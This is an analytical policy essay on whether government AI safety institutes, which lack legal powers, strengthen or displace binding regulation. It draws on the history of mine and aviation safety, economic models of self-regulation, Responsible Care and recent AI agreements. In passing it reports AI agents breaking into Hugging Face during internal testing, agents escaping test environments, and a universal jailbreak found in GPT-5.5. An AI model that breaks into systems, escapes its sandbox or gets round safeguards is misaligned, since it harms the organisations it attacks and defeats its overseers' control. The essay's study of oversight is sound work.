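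Of the powers these institutes lack, a right to evidence seems the most valuable for an institute itself to hold. The two accident boards have this right, and they influence regulators even though they cannot write rules. Euro NCAP manages without it only because it can buy the cars it tests. An AI institute can buy access to a model on sale, but not to one that a developer is still testing or using privately. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluator METR was able to investigate, but a body with the NTSB's powers could have demanded the records without anyone's agreement.

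Evidence alone was not enough when safety was expensive. Owners ignored most of the inspectors' advice in the 1940s, and the FAA resisted the collision equipment for well over a decade. Someone had to be able to compel the change, but it did not have to be the technical agency. For AI, this supports giving the institute access and giving a separate regulator the power to stop a release. A small country could provide some of that access on its own by giving its institute a right to incident records from banks and hospitals that use AI.

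### Harms with no track record

The comparison with AI safety institutes is weakest for catastrophic risk, because these earlier agencies could all learn from accidents. When coal mining killed about 2,000 people a year, a safety measure that prevented a tenth of the deaths would have saved 200 lives annually. That was enough to show up in the figures within a few years, so engineers and legislators could see which measures worked and how much they helped.

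Rare AI catastrophes offer no such feedback, even on a very effective rule. If a rule halved a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of 50 years without a catastrophe would be about 78%, compared with 61% without the rule. Going 50 years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the rule had worked.

Legislators also tended to act only after people had died. The mining laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969 all followed explosions, and the agreement on collision equipment followed a crash. A society can recover from a mine explosion and pass a better law, but it may not have that opportunity after an engineered pandemic, so another delay like the Bureau's 31-year wait for a right of entry would be dangerous.

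Near misses can partly substitute for accidents as evidence. Aviation investigators learn from aircraft that almost collide, and AI agents that escape a test environment provide similar evidence about loss of control. These incidents also happen often enough for investigators to compare them. Attempts to build biological weapons are much harder to study, because a failed attempt may leave no public trace and the only record may be in a developer's logs. NIST's encryption contest is probably a better precedent for that danger than any accident board, because skilled attackers tested the ciphers before anyone depended on them. An AI institute would have to keep repeating such tests, however, because a developer can change a model or its safeguards the day after a test, whereas a cipher stays the same.

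## Do institutes without powers help industry avoid regulation?

The Bureau of Mines existed for 31 years before Congress let its staff enter a mine without the owner's permission. Critics of AI safety institutes fear a similar delay in regulating AI and think the institutes could help cause it. If they did, an institute could do useful work and still leave people less safe than if it had never opened.

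The argument has four premises:

- An institute gives the impression that someone is in charge of the danger.
- This impression lowers the demand for a law.
- The law would have reduced the risk by more than the institute does.
- Institutes depend on developers' goodwill, so they soften their findings.

An institute could keep a better law from passing even if it reports its findings honestly, and softening them would make the harm worse. This harm doesn't arise if the law would have been useless or was never going to pass.

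### Who makes the argument

Few critics defend every premise, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, comes closest. In May 2024 it observed that most governments had chosen not to write binding rules for advanced AI, and that several had set up institutes "instead". It compared the result to a system in which drug companies write the standards for testing their own drugs and regulators cannot refuse approval. It argued that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

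The Ada Lovelace Institute did not argue that safety institutes make laws less likely, and it wants governments to keep testing. The institute's Andrew Strait said that evaluations "are worth investing in" as long as legislation and enforcement support them, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

Other critics mainly object to companies policing themselves. In the Brookings Institution article *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues for ensuring that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. At the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit, civil society groups called for "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures" in a statement included in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for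 regulation*. These objections apply to a government institute only if it makes self-regulation look more reliable than it is.

### How voluntary action can pre-empt a law

Economists have studied regulatory pre-emption by self-regulation, in which voluntary action by industry lowers the demand for a binding law. The best-known model comes from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Consumers in the model can win a law, but only through a costly political campaign. Companies can discourage the campaign by voluntarily doing enough that consumers would gain little more from a law. A simplified version is:

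**v = G − L**

- G is what the public would gain from the law.
- L is what it would cost the public to win the law.
- v is the value of the voluntary measures that companies have to offer.

If G is 100 and L is 30, companies have to offer measures worth 70. If the campaign cost only 10, they would have to offer 90, and if it cost more than 100, they could safely offer nothing. The model therefore predicts that companies do more when the public can organise easily. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases when membership of conservation groups rose.

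In the example, the public gets 70 whether it campaigns or accepts the offer. Companies avoid the cost of the stricter law, and nobody spends money on a political fight. The economists showed that, under certain conditions, self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

An institute can change this bargain in two ways. By publishing evidence of danger, it makes a law easier to win, so L falls and companies have to offer more. But its involvement can also make the companies' measures look better than they are. Suppose the institute's evidence cuts L from 30 to 20, so companies now need the public to value their measures at 80. If the institute's involvement leads the public to overvalue the measures by 30, measures worth only 50 will be enough. The public would then be 20 worse off than without the institute.

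### When the public ends up worse off

Lyon defended pre-emption in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation* magazine, 2003). He argued that if voluntary measures disappoint, campaigners can still use the money and energy they saved to demand a law later. That is reasonable for pollution that accumulates slowly, but much less reassuring for an AI catastrophe or the release of a dangerous open-weight model, because a law passed afterwards would come too late.

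The model also includes only people who can campaign. Suppose the law would bring foreigners benefits worth 200, and the voluntary measures would bring them 70% of that, or 140. A bargain that accepted voluntary measures instead of the law would leave them 60 worse off, and they would have had no say in it. A Kenyan who could die in a pandemic that began with an American AI model cannot vote for the American law that might prevent it, and neither can people not yet born.

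Companies must also keep their promises after the campaign ends. The benefits of self-regulation depend on companies making a genuine effort, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a study of how company practices affect support for laws.

Voluntary government programmes can also give an industry more reason to fight a bill, if it expects the government to offer help and good publicity after the bill fails. Lyon called this the "dark side" of such programmes. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, met fierce opposition and dropped it by June. Later that year it announced subsidies and a series of voluntary programmes for energy efficiency.

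Fleckinger and Glachant reached a similarly discouraging result in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*. In their model, self-regulation benefits society if the government's only alternative is a compulsory rule, but harms it if the government opts for a voluntary agreement. Safety institutes work through voluntary agreements, so the AI case is closer to the one in which self-regulation does harm.

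### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action reduces support for laws. They asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict rules such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described voluntary measures by companies and asked again. Modest measures reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, especially when every company in the industry took part.

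The researchers varied how many companies joined and how much they did. For example, half or all of the companies might promise to use 30% or 70% recycled plastic. In simulations based on the results, reported in Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without any self-regulation, 16% when all companies took weak measures, and 4% when all took strong measures. Weak measures by the whole industry therefore had about four-fifths of the effect of strong ones.

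This is good evidence that people can mistake wide participation for effective protection. However, the participants considered hypothetical environmental promises rather than a government institute, and they heard no opposing campaign. A government institute might reassure people more than a company promise does, or alarm them by publishing what it finds.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

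After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies feared new regulation. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association did not require outside checks, and by the late 1990s it had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

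King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the programme's members became cleaner, using official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of these companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

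Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

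The chemical industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by almost half over the period. Companies outside Responsible Care improved at least as fast as members, but someone who looked only at members could easily have credited the program with their progress. The same mistake is possible with AI safeguards, which have improved at companies that work with institutes but might have improved anyway.

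*Policing Pollution* (1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified weaknesses in the programme and recommended a different approach to regulation. One basic problem is that a company can share the industry's good name without paying for its own improvements. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a failure often harms the whole industry, not just the company responsible.

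Responsible Care now includes outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The council reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with similar non-members, it is impossible to tell from this figure whether the audits solved the problem.

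### When self-regulation does improve conduct

The American nuclear industry had more success. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Unlike the chemical association, INPO could turn to a federal regulator with the power to close plants. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one case.

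Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and each suffers if another has an accident. But American power companies faced little competition, whereas AI developers are racing one another, and no federal regulator can close their laboratories.

Outside audits seem to help even when the standard is voluntary. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires such audits, complied with clean-air law better than they otherwise would have. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when government inspectors watched them closely, and less likely when they had poor records.

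King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The chemical industry's programme had no informed outsider in its early years. An AI institute can be one, but it cannot impose penalties, so a regulator would have to act on its findings.

### The testing framework of August 2026

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. It had not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported.

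Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether a voluntary system is good enough. A legislator deciding whether to support a law needs to know which models the government tests, for which dangers, and what happens when a model fails. The administration may have good reasons to hide the test questions on weapons, but it could describe the procedure without revealing them. An unpublished framework also lets officials claim to have a testing system when outsiders can't check how strict it is.

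### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the president published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI.

The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far the models do what their developers intend). They also promised to give their oversight staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking other systems, to have outsiders evaluate their controls, and to have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the announcement included no means of enforcement. Trump called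 the agreement "morally binding".

Some of these promises could reduce catastrophic risk if the companies keep them. Controls inside a company cover models before release, including during internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the companies will choose how to meet broad requirements, as chemical companies did under Responsible Care. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the break-in. An outside auditor would need to check whether managers acted on such warnings, not just whether the company had a procedure for receiving them.

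The agreement resembles the combination of many participants and modest obligations that, relative to its cost, worked best for companies in Malhotra's simulations. Its six signatories include most of the leading American developers, but not Microsoft or any Chinese developer.

The White House secured an earlier set of promises from AI companies in 2023. Its *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presents them as a step towards legal rules and records that the companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In 2026 the president opposed federal legislation, and Duball describes the new agreement as a stopgap while Congress remained deadlocked.

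The new agreement could still lead to a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters the agreement was "a start", and that the White House was considering giving it legal force. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path to self-regulation. Whether the agreement displaces a law will depend partly on whether the administration chooses legal force or self-regulation.

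### Institutes as a reason not to legislate

At least one head of government has presented an institute as an alternative to early regulation. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised a safety institute in a speech that also explained why he would not rush to regulate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said Britain would instead build the ability to test models inside government.

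This supports the critics, though Sunak was arguing about when to regulate. If ministers must understand AI before they regulate it, they should no longer have that excuse for waiting once an institute has helped them understand it. Three years later, the business secretary rejected compulsory testing because he doubted a British law could restrain foreign companies, not because the institute made such a law unnecessary.

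OpenAI has sought relief from other rules in exchange for cooperating with an institute. In its March 2025 proposals for the US AI Action Plan, it suggested a voluntary partnership with the federal government, perhaps through a redesigned safety institute, that would protect participating companies from state AI laws. That August, it asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. These proposals are the most direct evidence for the critics' fear, because they would have replaced a legal duty with an agreement that a company can leave at any time.

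The company used the institute as an argument against state regulation, but California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, the following month without such a general exemption.

Supporters of oversight can use an institute's work in a similar way. Gadinis (2026), a law professor, argued against a federal AI regulator in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* because the president could control it by dismissing its leaders. He cited the British institute's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as evidence that outsiders already test models. He proposed instead that an independent body write standards and that auditors check whether companies follow them.

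His model is international accounting. The profession set up its own standards committee in 1973 and controlled it until the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it became independent. The committee did so in 2001, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. The voluntary rules became binding, but only after a regulator used its power to demand changes.

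### Did laws become less likely?

If institutes strongly reduced the demand for laws, places that created one should rarely have regulated frontier developers afterwards. The record is mixed.

| Place | Institute | Binding rules for developers, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | None. The promised AI bill did not follow |
| United States | November 2023 | No general federal law, but laws in California and New York |
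| Japan | February 2024 | A 2025 law without penalties |
| Singapore | 2024 | None for frontier developers, but guidelines for financial firms |
| South Korea | November 2024 | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 |
| India | Not yet formally constituted | None. The consultation paper is late |

South Korea had nearly finished its law when its institute opened, so its example shows that a country can have both, but not that the institute helped the law pass. Britain better fits the critics' claim that institutes help industry avoid regulation, although eight months after its institute opened, Labour promised legislation. A government may also prefer an institute because it already dislikes regulation, in which case the institute would not have caused the weak support for a law.

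More of the British public wanted AI regulation after the safety institute opened than before. The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes surveyed people on what would make them more comfortable with AI. In 2022–23, 62% chose laws and regulation. By late 2024, 72% did. ChatGPT and news about AI may have raised demand while the safety institute lowered it, but any reassurance from the institute was too weak to stop demand from growing.

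In the United States, politicians were still proposing stronger controls in September 2026. Gadinis lists both Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause until a new cabinet agency was set up, and Senator John Thune's proposal for an office that could block a model's release. A new movement called Team Human began campaigning for an international agreement to slow AI development.

Even a small effect could matter. In the earlier hypothetical example, a 12-percentage-point fall in the chance of a law was enough to cancel the benefit of preparing for one. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in opinion polls and a handful of national histories.

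### Would the law have been better?

Critics are right that a voluntary institute cannot do what a good law could, as the history of American coal mining suggests. But the law an institute displaces may be weak, with trivial fines like South Korea's or no rules for tests inside a company. Critics therefore need to compare the institute with a law the legislature might realistically have passed.

Political opposition or uncertainty seems to have mattered more than cost when Britain chose an institute over a regulator. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute put the cost of established safety regulators at more than £100 million a year, and thought AI regulation might cost more. AISI reportedly receives £80 million, so ministers were willing to spend nearly as much on a body without powers.

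### Have institutes softened their findings?

An institute that publishes harsh criticism may lose early access to the next model, so it has to weigh the value of one blunt report against what it might learn from future tests. Institutes with the best access are the most tempted to soften their reports, while a small institute that tests models already on sale to the public has much less to lose.

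AISI has published several findings that companies would have preferred not to see. It tested GPT-5.5 before launch and reported a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on many different requests. Its reports on Mythos 5's attacks on real people and on GPT-6 Astra were also awkward for the developers. It published the Astra report while the American request to withhold models was still in force.

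These reports show that dependence on access does not always silence an institute, but the public sees only what AISI published and cannot tell whether it softened any findings. When British officials lost access to Mythos 5.1, they responded mildly and stressed their continued collaboration with Anthropic. In the international network's joint language tests, the institutes did not reveal which of the two models had performed worse. Fear of losing access might explain both choices, but so might other motives, such as diplomacy or a focus on methods.

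The American institute's focus on Chinese models could also reflect a reluctance to criticise the companies that give it early access, though the president's instructions to the institute are a better-documented reason.

Dependence could also affect which tests an institute runs. The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of experts, and many evaluators among them thought current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. Companies have a commercial reason to prioritise faults that could embarrass them. Testers who can only send a model questions may also miss dangers that its training data would reveal. An institute that reports every result honestly could still give a false picture if it never examined the most important question.

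A parliamentary auditor with security clearance could check for both problems by comparing the institute's draft reports with the published versions, and its proposed tests with the tests developers allowed. If the institute repeatedly weakened its wording or dropped tests after developers commented, that would be good evidence of capture.

### The case that institutes make laws more likely

Defenders can argue that institutes strengthen the case for regulation, because legislators and ministers have used their work to call for stronger controls. The Commons committee that called for a new British regulator drew on AISI's experience of voluntary access, and the prime minister quoted the AISI directors' letter when he called for independent verification. A warning from government scientists is harder to dismiss as campaigning or marketing than one from an activist or a company.

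Testing can also show that a rule would be affordable. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later governments agreed to phase them out completely. Lyon argues that DuPont's promise convinced regulators because it showed that a phase-out was practical. DuPont also stood to gain, since it led its rivals in developing replacements.

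Frontier developers that already submit to tests might benefit from a law that placed the same burden on their competitors. Their cooperation gives legislators evidence of how long tests take and whether they delay releases. That evidence makes it harder to claim that compulsory testing is unworkable, though companies could still object to giving a regulator the power to act on the results.

Institutes also give governments credible outside evaluations, which companies cannot provide of their own work. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) traces the institutes to governments' need for such evaluations. Without AISI, a minister who doubted a developer's claims would have had fewer independent experts to ask.

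The strongest reply is that many governments that set up an institute could not have passed a law instead. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, describes voluntary programmes as possibly weak tools that governments use when opposition makes stronger ones impossible. For example, the American energy tax had already failed when the voluntary programmes of 1993 began, so closing those programmes would not have revived it.

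This reply is convincing for Kenya, which had no realistic prospect of binding American developers in 2024. Singapore's institute has not prevented the country's financial regulator from issuing guidelines on AI. The reply is less convincing for Britain, where a governing party had promised a law, and for American states, where companies offered voluntary federal agreements in place of rules that legislators were ready to pass.

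India faces a different version of the problem because its government has not yet formally set up its institute. An institute that exists mainly in official documents can reassure legislators without giving them any test results. The sensible response is to finish setting it up and be clear about its limits, since abandoning it would not produce a law.

### Safeguards that both sides could accept

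Institutes could publish a register of access to frontier models. For each launch, it would record when the institute asked for the model, when it received it, what kind of access it had, and whether another government intervened. Anthropic and OpenAI launched five models in September 2026, and for three of them the public still cannot tell whether AISI tested the model before release. A register would show whether it had, without exposing any secret test. Because the register would cover every company, an entry about one company would look less like an attack on it.

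The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a developer can change a model after an institute tests it, so each report should identify the exact version tested. Reports should also state plainly that a test is not an approval. AISI has said this since its founding, but more readers would see it if it appeared beside each result.

Independent audits have unusually wide support. Gadinis wants them even though he opposes a federal regulator, and the companies accepted outside evaluation in the Joint Commitment. Malhotra suggests that independent bodies monitor companies and publish their findings, since people otherwise judge a scheme mainly by how many companies join. The remaining dispute is over who chooses the auditors, who pays them and whether they can publish a bad result without the company's consent.

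Voluntary agreements could also have an end date. A government might let an agreement run for two years, then require ministers either to propose a law or to explain to parliament why none was needed. Companies accepted a similar principle in 2023, when they made promises that they intended to last only until regulation replaced them. A fixed date would reduce the risk that a temporary arrangement becomes permanent because nobody has to reconsider it.

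Ministers would need evidence to make that decision. A 2026 Ada Lovelace Institute report on AI in public services found that policymakers had focused on creating frameworks and voluntary commitments, and far less on whether they work (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). For frontier AI, useful evidence would include how many serious faults developers left unrepaired and how often they refused access. India or Kenya could ask its institute to publish similar figures for the banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI, where domestic law already gives the government more control.
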